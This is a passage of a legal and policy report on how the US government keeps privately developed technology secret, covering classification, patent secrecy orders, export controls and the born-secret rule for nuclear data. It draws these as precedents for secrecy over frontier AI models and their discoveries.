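# Government secrecy orders over privately developed technology as precedent for AI

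## How a state can keep private technology secret

A state can keep an invention, a research result or a piece of software secret even when someone outside the government produced it. Most state secrets concern things the state itself does or pays for, such as war plans, spies and weapons. Private technology is harder to keep secret by law because its maker normally owns it and may publish it.

Most of the cases with a public record are American. United States agencies have barred patent applicants from disclosing their inventions, claimed control over all nuclear information, required licences for encryption software and asked mathematicians to hold back papers. In 2026 the government restricted foreign access to two frontier models (AI models among the most capable then available), ordered a classified test for such models, and reportedly asked laboratories to pause research on cryptography.

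### Ordinary classification and where it stops

Classifying information means formally marking it as secret on national security grounds, which limits who may see it. In the United States, classification rests almost entirely on presidential orders. In *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026), Lauren Harper of the Knight First Amendment Institute calls nuclear weapons information the most notable exception, since Congress put it under its own statute.

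President Barack Obama set the current classification rules in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which no later president has replaced. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, still treated the order as governing in August 2026. Its director had just signed new procedures for the panel that hears declassification appeals, and ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) presents them as consistent with the order.

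Under that order an official may classify a piece of information only if four conditions hold together:

- The official has the legal authority to classify.
- The government owns the information, produced it or had it produced, or controls it.
- The information concerns one of eight listed subjects.
- The official has reason to expect damage to national security from disclosure, and can identify or describe that damage.

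The classification level depends on the damage expected from disclosure. Information is Confidential if disclosure would cause "damage", Secret if it would cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if it would cause "exceptionally grave damage". An official who cannot name an earlier declassification date normally sets one ten years ahead, but can set one up to 25 years ahead.

The list of subjects covers nearly everything a security agency would care about, including cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure. Whether the order applies to a private laboratory's work therefore depends almost entirely on the condition about ownership and control. That condition appears again in the order's definition of "information", which covers only what the government owns, produced, commissioned or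 controls. A company's own discovery falls outside that definition.

Suppose a company with no government contract, working on its own computers, finds a weakness in a widely used cipher. Cryptology is on the list and an official could easily describe the damage, but the official cannot classify the finding because the government did not pay for it and does not own or control it. If the company tells the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, the agency can presumably classify its own memo about the weakness, but that would not by itself stop the company from disclosing it.

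The order also gives basic research limited protection. Officials cannot classify basic scientific research information "not clearly related to the national security", but they can still classify government research that clearly is.

The order's main ambiguity is the word "control", which it does not define. For records that contractors and grantees keep, it ties an agency's control to the terms of the contract, licence, certificate or grant. The natural reading is that control comes from a legal instrument the private party has accepted, and that an agency's strong interest in the subject is not enough. The order's penalties, which include reprimand, suspension and loss of access, similarly apply only to federal employees and to contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. They do not cover a laboratory with no such tie, though criminal statutes such as the Espionage Act reach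 more widely.

Ordinary classification does not cover a private company's own discoveries, but it can still cover what the company writes about the government's secrets. The order separates original classification, the first decision that something must be secret, from derivative classification, which covers any new document that restates or paraphrases information already classified. According to Harper, the last government-wide count, for 2017, showed 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 for each original. An engineer with a security clearance who learns a secret government threshold for dangerous models and writes it into an internal memo has produced a classified memo.

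### Five routes around the limit

A government that wants to keep a private discovery secret therefore needs some other power or the owner's cooperation. American agencies have used five methods.

An inventor who applies for a patent has to describe the invention to a government office. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies impose a secrecy order on an application that bears on national security. The order forbids the applicant to disclose the invention and stops the patent from being granted. Agencies cannot impose such an order if the inventor never files an application.

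Congress can also make a whole subject secret by statute. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did this for nuclear information by creating a legal category, Restricted Data, that is secret unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret" because the information is secret as soon as it exists, whoever produced it, without any official having to act.

The Commerce Department controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which require a licence before certain goods, software or technical information go to foreign countries or persons. The EAR also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". Americans may still share the technology with one another, so this is not strictly secrecy, but a company with foreign staff and customers may notice little difference.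 *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a June 2026 letter that required a licence before Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models went to any foreign person anywhere.

A state can use contracts to impose secrecy on people whom the general law does not cover. Under Executive Order 13526, a contractor or grantee who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The threat of losing government business can also enforce silence on other matters. CBS News, in *Trump's new executive order tells federal contractors to check with White House*, reported a late 2026 order under which contractors risk termination if they give Congress communications that the White House considers privileged.

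Finally, officials can ask for cooperation, which the recipient may refuse. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on frontier models, is on its face a request of this kind. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, notes that the order describes its framework for government access to models as voluntary and rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. A company that also wants contracts and export licences from the government may still feel less free to refuse.

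A request is the weakest of these instruments in law, but one episode suggests that it can still matter a great deal. Before the United States had any nuclear secrecy statute, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold papers that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts what happened after one measurement, of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, was withheld. It indicated that graphite, a form of carbon, would work well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Conditions favored voluntary secrecy in this case, because few people had to agree, they shared an enemy, and the other side happened to make a mistake. The basic science of fission was already public, so withholding the papers protected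 particular steps and not the idea of a bomb.

The routes apply under different conditions. A patent secrecy order requires a patent application, export licensing applies to transfers to foreigners, a contract binds those who sign it, and a request depends on the recipient's consent. Only a statute on the nuclear model binds someone merely for discovering something. That is why such a statute recurs in proposals for secrecy over AI research, and why it raises the hardest constitutional problem.

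### Prior restraint and takings

A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before it is published. American courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. They are more tolerant of penalties after publication, on the theory that the speaker has at least been able to speak and the public has heard the speech.

The modern doctrine against prior restraint dates from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law allowed courts to shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a county prosecutor used it against a Minneapolis weekly that had accused local officials of dealings with gangsters. The Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four. It reasoned that the Constitution protects the press chiefly by preventing restraints before publication, and that officials who thought they had been libelled could sue afterwards. The majority allowed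 for exceptions. In its best-known example, a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships.

Forty years later the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), tested how wide that exception was. The *Times* had begun publishing extracts from a Top Secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, and the Nixon administration sued to stop first the *Times* and then the *Washington Post*. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three, about two weeks after the first court order against the *Times*. In a short joint opinion, the Court held little more than that the government had not met its heavy burden of justification. All nine justices also wrote separately, so although the outcome was clear, it is less clear what rule the case set. Later lawyers took up the wording of Justice Potter Stewart, who would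 have required proof that disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation or its people.

The newspapers won the Pentagon Papers case even though the documents belonged to the government, which had classified them. A laboratory that wants to publish its own work would seem to have a stronger claim. But the papers were a history, and the harm from publishing them came through diplomacy and public opinion. A working method for breaking a cipher or making a weapon is much closer to the sailing dates of troopships, which the Supreme Court gave in Near v. Minnesota as an example of information a government could stop from being published in wartime.

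Mark and Scher conclude that a scheme to classify AI research would count as a classic prior restraint and would have to pass Stewart's test. That might mean convincing a judge that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues ends its makers did not intend, is a direct and immediate danger. They are more optimistic about a licensing system for the release of models, which they class as an administrative prior restraint and expect courts to allow if the procedure has adequate safeguards. Both conclusions are tentative because, by their account, few courts have ruled on the secrecy of research. One reason is that agencies often settle leak cases quietly, since a prosecutor who takes a leak to trial may have to reveal more secrets to prove that the first one mattered.

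The Fifth Amendment also protects owners by requiring the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Courts can treat a severe enough restriction on property as a taking, even if the government does not seize it. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. However, the remedy for a taking is usually money, which does not restore the owner's freedom to publish.

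### Four things to keep secret about a frontier model

"Keeping an AI model secret" can mean at least four things, and a power that works for one may be useless for another.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run it. They are the most natural target for export control because they sit in files on machines that a company can guard, and hardly anyone needs to read them. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a January 2025 rule, since rescinded, put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. Weights probably also have little claim to protection as speech. Mark and Scher argue that weights instruct a machine and convey nothing from one person to another. They compare weights to the machine-readable code that an appeals court declined to treat as speech in a 1990s encryption case.

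Unlike model weights, the methods used to train a model are also held in employees' memories, and employees take that knowledge with them when they resign. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the term "algorithmic secrets" for insights that let a developer train a powerful model with fewer resources or unlock new capabilities, and suggests that their security is probably more neglected than that of weights. Companies increasingly leave these insights unpublished for commercial reasons, so the government and the owner may both want secrecy for a while. If their interests diverge, the owner has a better free-speech argument than it would have over weights, because people write, read and discuss training code much as they do a textbook. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects training code, though perhaps less strongly in a company than in a university.

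A finding about what a model can do may fit in one sentence, for example that a certain model can break into a certain kind of network unaided. Its legal position depends on who ran the test. The result belongs to the laboratory if it tested the model alone, but if a government agency ran the test, the result is the government's own product and ordinary classification applies. Executive Order 14409 takes the second approach. Lennett reports that it calls for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models and has the NSA decide which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models".

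The last object is what a model has discovered, such as a flaw in a cipher or a route to a new compound. Once someone has written the discovery down, it no longer depends on the model, so locking up the weights will not stop it from circulating. Even if a government suppresses the discovery, another laboratory's model or a mathematician may still arrive at it independently. A person who wants to publish it also has a fairly ordinary free-speech claim, since Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text that people produce with a language model as those people's speech. The closest historical parallels are the academic papers on codes that worried the NSA in the late 1970s, although those papers had human authors whom officials could contact.

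## Patent secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing a description detailed enough for a skilled person to make the invention. If the invention is useful for building weapons, the patent office would be publishing instructions that anyone could read. Secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 exist to prevent that.

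### From a wartime measure to permanent law

Congress first gave the patent office the power to order inventions kept secret in 1917, for the First World War. It revived the power in July 1940, after the fall of France and more than a year before the United States entered the Second World War. The economist Daniel Gross describes the wartime program in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022). Patent examiners forwarded any application that seemed to bear on national defense to technical staff from four war agencies. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose secrecy, but lifting an order required all four agencies to agree and took two to six months. One official wrote in 1945 that reviewers naturally tended to "play it safe" and leave orders in place.

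By Gross's estimate, the office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, or one for roughly every 25 applications, on subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. At the end of August 1945 a new commissioner of patents called the agencies together, and they agreed to cancel every order on 30 November except those that an agency asked to keep. Fewer than 800 orders remained in force at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy.

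The patent office kept its wartime authority until 1952, when the wartime emergency formally ended. Nestor (2026) explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that Congress passed the Invention Secrecy Act in 1951 because the coming peace treaty with Japan would have opened the applications that were still secret. The Act kept the wartime penalties but added two protections for applicants. An order lasted only a year unless an agency asked for renewal, and the applicant could appeal.

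### One application from filing to patent

James Constant, a radar expert in Claremont, California, ran a one-man company from his home. In September 1969 he applied for a patent on a way to identify moving vehicles by using radar to read a coded label fixed to a freight car, bus or shipping container. He later sued the government, so the Court of Claims' opinion in *Constant v. United States* (1982) records what happened to his application at each stage.

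The patent office screens applications before any defense agency sees them. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) quotes a court declaration by Robert Stoll, a former commissioner of patents, who said that the office's duties under the Act involve only a few dozen of its 10,000 or so employees. The screeners work from a list of sensitive technologies, and Nestor notes that the current list is classified. A 1971 list that has become public covers chemical warfare agents, but also solar photovoltaic generators and inflatable rafts. The government released a 2009 version with almost everything blacked out except the group headings, which match those of 1971. An inventor outside the defense world therefore has little way of knowing in advance whether an application will be flagged.

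The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* (Title 35, sections 181 to 188) sets the rules for the next step. If the commissioner of patents thinks that publishing a private invention might harm national security, he must let the Defense Department, the government's nuclear authorities and any other agency that the President has designated as a defense agency inspect the application. Everyone who reads it signs a dated acknowledgement. If the head of one of those agencies concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the commissioner must issue a secrecy order, without weighing the invention's civilian value against the risk.

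This test is looser than the one for ordinary classification because the Act requires only the agency's opinion, and no one has to identify or describe the damage.

Constant received his order in May 1970, almost eight months after filing, on the recommendation of a military panel called the Armed Services Patent Advisory Board. The order surprised him because he knew that the type of radar he was using was no longer classified. It forbade him to disclose the contents of his application to anyone who did not already know of the invention. An accompanying permit let him talk to government employees and to people an agency head had approved. It did not cover his own lawyer, and he obtained a separate permit to talk to him only in April 1971.

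Some orders leave the applicant more room. The patent office's formal name is the United States Patent and Trademark Office, and the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types:

- Type 1 is essentially an export control. It permits wide use of the technical data inside the country and lets the applicant file in certain foreign countries.
- Type 2 puts the application under the same handling rules as other classified material.
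- Type 3, the general order, covers everything else, including orders from agencies outside the Defense Department.

Examination normally continues while a secrecy order is in force. Once the examiner finds that the invention qualifies for a patent, the patent office holds the application until the order ends.

A secrecy order lasts for one year. The commissioner must renew it each time the agency reports an affirmative finding that the national interest still requires secrecy, and the Act sets no limit on the number of renewals. In wartime, orders remain in effect without renewal until a year after hostilities end. During a national emergency declared by the President, they remain in effect without renewal until six months after the emergency ends. The Act does not require the emergency to be related to the invention.

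Five days after the order, Constant petitioned the commissioner to rescind it, and was refused nearly eleven months later. In June 1971 he appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the patent office, and the order ended that August after 15 months in force. He received his patent in September 1972. The patent attorney Steve Hansen points out in *Your patent sucks* (2026) that both remedies are inside the government and that an applicant cannot simply ask a court to lift the order. Few applicants seem to use even these remedies. The USPTO expects about five petitions for rescission a year, while more than 6,000 orders are in force.

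An applicant who violates an order can lose the patent, along with every claim against the government based on the invention. The criminal penalty is a fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison.

The Act also prevents inventors from avoiding American review by filing abroad first. Anyone seeking a foreign patent on an invention made in the United States may need a foreign filing licence from USPTO, and an inventor who files without one can lose the American patent. An ordinary American application counts as a request for this licence, but an inventor who wants to file abroad first has to petition separately. USPTO expects nearly 7,000 such petitions a year. Inventors therefore encounter the Act far more often through the licence than through a secrecy order.

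### Government inventions, "John Doe" orders and the numbers

Most secrecy orders cover work that the government paid for. The Act gives agencies a slightly easier test when the government has a property interest in the invention. The agency head need only believe that disclosure *might* be detrimental, while for a purely private invention the agency head must believe that it *would* be. No outsider routinely reviews these opinions, so it is hard to say whether the difference in wording matters in practice.

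An order on a purely private invention is called a "John Doe" order. These orders raise the serious constitutional questions, because they restrain people who never accepted secrecy as a condition of a job or contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the patent office's counts for fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and an earlier edition covers 2015 to 2019. Fiscal years end on 30 September.

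| Fiscal year | In effect at year end | New | Rescinded | New John Doe orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5,579 | 95 | 36 | 15 |
| 2016 | 5,680 | 121 | 20 | 49 |
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
| 2019 | 5,878 | 88 | 2 | 48 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

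The total keeps rising mainly because agencies rarely rescind orders. Over these ten years they imposed 1,195 and rescinded 244, or about 24 a year out of nearly 6,000 in effect. The yearly review that Congress added in 1951 therefore seems to end in renewal almost every time. The published counts do not show how long John Doe orders last compared with the rest, so Constant's 15 months could be typical for private inventors or unusually short.

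John Doe orders made up just under a quarter of the new orders. They averaged 39 a year in the first half of the decade and 15 a year in the second. The NSA sponsored only nine new orders of any kind in the ten years. This suggests that cryptography is now a small part of the program, although other agencies can also request orders on ciphers.

The number of new orders nearly tripled in fiscal 2024 to 356, including 168 from the Navy and 113 from the Air Force, but none fell on a private inventor. The counts do not include a reason for the increase. IPWatchdog reported a figure from the 2025 litigation of about 50 orders a year out of 600,000 applications, which fits fiscal 2020 but is far too low for 2023 or 2024.

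Hansen reports 6,543 orders in effect and 18 John Doe orders for fiscal 2025, but he names no source. A net rise of 72 in a year would be unremarkable, though the latest published table that cites the patent office's own figures is for 2024.

Lifting an order does not always lead to a patent. After 77 orders were rescinded in fiscal 2018, the Federation of American Scientists asked whether any of the released inventions had since been patented, and the patent office replied that it had no record of any. Some may have been patented later, but after years or decades of secrecy an owner may see little point in paying for a patent.

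### What an inventor must prove to be paid

The Act provides for compensation for damage caused by a secrecy order and for the government's use of the invention. An applicant can claim it once the patent office gives notice that it would have allowed the patent but for the order. The applicant first applies to the agency that requested secrecy. If the two cannot agree on a settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of the amount it considers just, and the applicant can then sue for the rest. An owner who did not apply to the agency can sue directly once the patent is issued.

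Constant sued in September 1978, one day short of six years after his patent issued. The government argued that the order had not delayed the patent and so had caused no damage the court could compensate. In 1980 the Court of Claims rejected that argument and sent the case to trial, but warned that he would need "real concrete evidence of damage".

He argued that the order had silenced him while the market for vehicle identification was forming, and that large corporations had taken that market by the time he could speak freely. He claimed lost profits, business losses, the cost of fighting the order, interference with his right to compete, and harm from late foreign filings. He was the only witness at the trial.

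The court reviewed his correspondence and found other reasons for each failure. Bank of America had refused him a loan four days after he applied, without mentioning the order. Another bank had told him he was really looking for an investor. Several companies had shown some interest in his proposals, but none cited the order in their letters as a reason for declining. The railroad association did cite the order when it returned his proposal, but the railroads had already chosen a rival system in 1967, and a later study found that system's labels on 92 percent of the freight cars sampled in July 1971. After the order ended, the Port of New York Authority invited him to demonstrate his system on buses, and he could not build a prototype in time. The court dismissed the case in 1982.

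The decision looks right on that evidence. But the standard would be much harsher on an inventor with a better product who obeyed the order strictly, because that inventor would have approached no customers and would have no letters showing what one might have paid. Hansen similarly argues that an invention that has never reached the market leaves little evidence of its value, and that the secrecy order may be what kept it off the market. A 1980 House committee report, which Nestor quotes, called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

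Courts have had few chances to relax the rule. In *Honeywell International, et al v. USA* (2008), the Court of Federal Claims counted only three precedential decisions under the Act by then. In *Linick v. USA* (2012), the same court still asked for proof that the order had caused actual damage.

Some inventors have waited far longer than Constant. In *Halpern v. United States*, the patent office found in 1951 that claims in a 1945 application were allowable, but the secrecy order was still in force in 1956. Courthouse News' *Inventor Of Secret Goggles Can't Sue Government* reports that the patent office withheld a patent on night-vision goggles for 14 years. The Court of Federal Claims then ruled that the inventor, who had assigned the invention to his employer, had no standing to sue for compensation.

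### The free-speech challenge

A John Doe order forbids a private person to describe his own idea, so it looks like a classic prior restraint. No court seems to have decided whether such an order is constitutional, because of when an inventor can sue.

Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic had invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, and the Air Force had obtained secrecy orders on it. In 2014 they sued for compensation and argued that the Act violated the First Amendment by stopping them from speaking to potential customers. By then the government had lifted the orders. In September 2015 the court held that any injury to their speech was in the past, so they had no standing to seek a ruling on it. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the government settled the compensation claim three months later for $63,000.

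Nestor searched two legal databases and found this to be essentially the only serious First Amendment challenge to a secrecy order on record. She argues that the law leaves almost no good moment to bring one:

- Before an order exists, the inventor can hardly prove that one is coming. In *Farag v. DTRA* (2007), a man who had applied for a patent on cheap uranium enrichment sued because the government had refused to put it under secrecy. The court called the danger he described "too remote and generalized".
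- After the order ends, the inventor faces the same objection as the Damnjanovics.
- While the order is in force, the inventor has standing, but the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold sensitive evidence and sometimes have the whole case dismissed.

The last option, a closed court hearing, is narrow. The appeals court in *Halpern* accepted that a judge could hear a secrecy-order case behind closed doors if this carried no serious risk of revealing military secrets. Nestor proposes that Congress improve this closed review and preserve an inventor's standing after the order ends.

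How a court would rule on the merits is uncertain. The government could argue that the inventor accepted the conditions of the patent system by choosing to apply. That seems a fair reason to withhold the patent, but a weaker one for forbidding the inventor to discuss the idea in a lecture or a journal. Still, some patent applications surely describe weapons in enough detail to meet even Justice Stewart's test in the Pentagon Papers case. Nestor accepts this and thinks a court could uphold the Act as a whole but find it unconstitutional as applied to a particular inventor.

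### What secrecy did to later invention

The mass cancellation of November 1945 gave Gross an unusual way to measure the effects of secrecy. Thousands of orders ended on the same day, so an application from 1940 could have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. He used the records of three wartime agencies to identify 8,475 secret applications, about three-quarters of the likely total. He then linked them to a database of nearly 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979. He left out the atomic bomb project's patents because the government had exempted them from the cancellation.

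Companies that had received many orders moved their patenting away from the affected technologies, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Some stopped patenting altogether for a time. The effect was strongest among firms outside the government's wartime research effort. It was weaker among large firms, perhaps because these firms had other lines of work or benefited when secrecy also held back their rivals. A case study of the chemical company Du Pont suggests that secrecy kept inventions off the market while it lasted.

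Secrecy also seems to have reduced others' later work on these inventions. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) reports, from an earlier version of the study, that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 percent more citations than those filed in 1940. Gross found that later patents from firms outside the war effort were less likely to cite patents that had been secret for a long time. He attributes this to a missing generation of follow-on inventions.

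Gross also concludes that the policy worked. He searched other patents and the wider literature for new technical terms from the titles of secret patents, and found that they rarely appeared until the war was over. This is good evidence that the technology stayed out of print, but it doesn't show what foreign intelligence services learned. Wartime discipline may also have kept some of these terms out of print even without secrecy orders.

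According to Gross, a 2020 work by Gaétan de Rassenfosse, Gabriele Pellegrino and Emilio Raiteri uses present-day secrecy orders to argue that publishing patents helps other inventors. He groups it with studies finding that disclosure benefits local patenting, citations or licensing. Some legal scholars doubt that inventors learn much from patents, because lawyers draft them to reveal as little as possible and often advise engineers not to read them. Gross's own results cannot fully settle that dispute. A secrecy order bars the inventor from disclosing the invention in any form, so the harm Gross measured may come from lost conversations, sales and papers as much as from the unpublished patent.

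Secrecy orders are also much rarer today than in the 1940s. Gross counts 1,171 among 5.8 million patent applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000. The total cost to the economy is presumably far smaller too, even if an order harms an individual company just as much.

### The British power and Szilard's patent

Britain has a similar power in section 22 of the Patents Act 1977, which lets the head of the patent office restrict publication of an application that might endanger national security or public safety. The American law of 1940 also mentioned public safety, but the 1951 Act refers only to national security. British officials have been more open about what they look for. Nestor contrasts their 2008 screening list, released with few redactions, with the almost blank American list of a year later. The two systems cooperate, so an applicant under the lightest type of American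 order can still file in the United Kingdom. The inventor of the best-known British secret patent wanted the secrecy himself. Leo Szilard, who later persuaded fellow physicists to withhold papers on fission, applied in 1934 for a British patent on a nuclear chain reaction driven by neutrons. He assigned it to the Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret, and the British government did not publish it until 1949.

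### Inventors who never file

Szilard's idea became an official secret only because he took it to the patent office and then offered it to the Admiralty. The American Act also depends on the inventor applying for a patent. In 1979, a year after secrecy orders on the cipher inventions of George Davida and Carl Nicolai caused an outcry, the director of the NSA said that if an inventor had published in an academic journal instead, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order".

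Patent law now makes it easier to publish an invention before filing. Since 2013, an inventor has been able to disclose an invention anywhere in the world and still apply for an American patent within a year. By the time the screeners see the application, there may be no secret left to protect. Nestor considers this a serious weakness in the Act. However, inventors who publish first may lose patent rights in China and some European countries, where the rules are much stricter. A company that wants patents worldwide therefore still has a strong reason to file before it publishes, and the Act works best for this kind of applicant.

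A company can also skip patents and keep the invention as a trade secret. At the August 1945 meeting, some officials feared that a peacetime secrecy law would lead inventors to hide their work. In 2012, the patent office asked for comments on extending secrecy orders to protect "economic security", meaning the commercial return on American research. Industry groups warned that this would lead companies to do less research or stop using the patent system.

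The owner of a trade secret decides how long to keep it secret. Defense agencies may never learn that it exists, and the owner can sell or publish it without violating a secrecy order. Much the same is true of AI laboratories, because the Act can reach them only through the inventions they try to patent. If another researcher independently develops an invention already under a secrecy order and publishes it without applying for a patent, the government has no order under the Act to enforce against that researcher.

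## Nuclear information that is secret from birth

Unlike a patent secrecy order, the Atomic Energy Act's born-secret rule applies even if no one has applied for a patent. The government has long interpreted the rule as covering people with no government funding, contract or security clearance, but it has rarely had to defend that interpretation in court.

### The fission scientists' agreement

German scientists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in late 1938, and physicists elsewhere soon saw that a chain reaction might produce an explosive more powerful than any before it. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, describes the debate over whether to keep publishing. Many physicists resisted secrecy at first because their work had depended for decades on freely sharing results. In April 1940, American scientists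 agreed among themselves to withhold papers that might help Germany.

*Security Classification of Information*, a history of the American system, calls the restrictions extraordinary because most of these scientists worked at universities with a long tradition of open publication. The agreement held even for major discoveries. After the discovery of plutonium in December 1940, researchers led by Glenn Seaborg at the University of California submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*. The details stayed out of print until after the war, as Bernstein notes in *Secrets*, his review of Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data*.

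The silence in the journals also alerted the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov to the American research. Early in 1942 he learned that a referee had advised against giving him a Stalin Prize for his work on uranium because foreign scientists had shown no interest in it. He looked through the American and British journals, found nothing on fission, and noticed that Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and other leading scientists were no longer publishing in them. He concluded that the Americans had made the research secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a uranium bomb. A Soviet bomb project had a scientific head by that October, though it is hard to say how much Flyorov's letter contributed.

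Government secrecy replaced voluntary secrecy when the Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942. Only about twenty officials had formal access to information from every part of the project. Its secrecy rules also bound many employees of private companies and universities, which no American secrecy program had done before. In a study for the House committee, Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, traced the doctrine that nuclear information is secret from birth to this experience. Everything about the bomb had been secret from the start, and Congress wrote that into law.

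### The Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954

Congress nearly chose to leave basic nuclear science open. Many prominent nuclear scientists objected when it appeared that the War Department would keep its wartime controls over research, and the bill that Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945 reflected their concerns. It promised "free dissemination" of basic scientific information and would have let a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) restrict only technical information about how to apply the science.

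McMahon's committee changed course over the next four months. News broke of Soviet espionage against atomic projects in the United States and Canada, and Secretary of War Robert Patterson testified that the Espionage Act did not stop anyone from passing on information of military value that private people had discovered. The committee gave up trying to separate basic science from technique, created the category of Restricted Data, and changed the title of the bill's section on information from "dissemination" to "control". The bill became law on 1 August 1946.

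Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 to bring private industry into nuclear power, but left the secrecy provisions largely as they were. Since then Restricted Data has meant "all data" concerning any of three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, which means plutonium, enriched uranium and similar substances;
- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

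The definition leaves out anything the government has declassified or removed from the category. To declassify Restricted Data, officials must conclude that publication would pose no "undue risk to the common defense and security". They often release a whole topic at once, and the AEC's general manager told Congress in 1956 that later discoveries on a released topic were not born classified. Releases also seem to be permanent. The Energy Department inherited the AEC's powers over this information, and in 1980 its deputy general counsel, Eric Fygi, doubted that the department could reclassify a topic after properly declassifying it.

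The criminal penalties apply to anyone who discloses Restricted Data, even if they obtained it lawfully. Someone who intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. Someone who has only "reason to believe" that the data will be used that way faces up to ten years. The Act also lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction against a person who is "about to" break the law. The government had no such provision in the Pentagon Papers case, and several justices cited the lack of authority from Congress as a reason to rule for the newspapers.

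The Act also covers inventors who do not seek patents. Anyone who makes an invention or discovery useful in producing nuclear material or atomic energy must, within six months, either apply for a patent or describe it fully to the government. Applicants may receive a secrecy order, and the Energy Department may tell those who report instead that their invention is Restricted Data. But the Act has gaps too. Department officials told the House committee that merely possessing Restricted Data is not a crime, and that private writers do not have to submit their work for clearance.

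This reverses ordinary classification, in which information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Restricted Data is secret from the start because of its subject, and it stays secret until the government declassifies it. On the government's reading of the Act, if a company finds a cheaper way to enrich uranium, the method is immediately Restricted Data, even if no official has heard of the company.

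It is less clear whether Congress meant to go that far. Neither Act mentions private work, either to include it in "all data" or to exempt it. Attorney General Tom Clark told the AEC in 1947 that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover it. He also admitted that this application was "not lacking in difficulties", and suggested that Congress might add words such as "whatever the source or origin" of the information. The AEC passed his letter to Congress, which took no action.

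### Gas centrifuges in the 1960s

For more than a decade the AEC avoided the question by having secret research done under contract. Companies that wanted its reactor data signed contracts or access agreements in which they agreed to follow its security rules.

The gas centrifuge made this harder. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate out uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. In 1960 several American companies began exploring centrifuge research. Private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent work, so keeping American firms out would have put them at a disadvantage in a growing market. But a centrifuge plant could be small and easy to hide. The AEC estimated that a country with limited industry, such as Israel or Brazil, could begin producing nuclear weapons with centrifuges in about six and a half years, according to records published by the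 National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents. AEC experts also thought that West Germany's centrifuge program, which was unclassified, was the most extensive in the world.

The AEC staff first proposed giving companies secret centrifuge data in return for their technical results and a licence to use their inventions. The staff immediately saw that a company that wanted no government data would have no reason to agree, so the AEC changed its access rules. From April 1961, the terms applied to centrifuge work "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired." Hewlett observes that the AEC was implying that private centrifuge research would inevitably produce Restricted Data.

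By 1963 the AEC's classification staff worried that these rules were too weak. Some companies were developing devices that had non-nuclear purposes but would also help make bomb material. The staff drafted a regulation, Part 26, that would require a permit to share privately produced Restricted Data. Under a July 1964 draft, Restricted Data included information generated "by any person even though he may never have been engaged" in government atomic work, which was the AEC's plainest statement of the doctrine so far.

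The AEC showed this draft privately to an industry association before publishing anything. The companies raised practical objections, chiefly that the AEC might let their trade secrets reach competitors, and the staff revised the text to satisfy them. The Justice Department was harder to satisfy. Wayne Barrett, a lawyer in its Office of Legal Counsel, went through the provisions on which the AEC relied and found them wanting:

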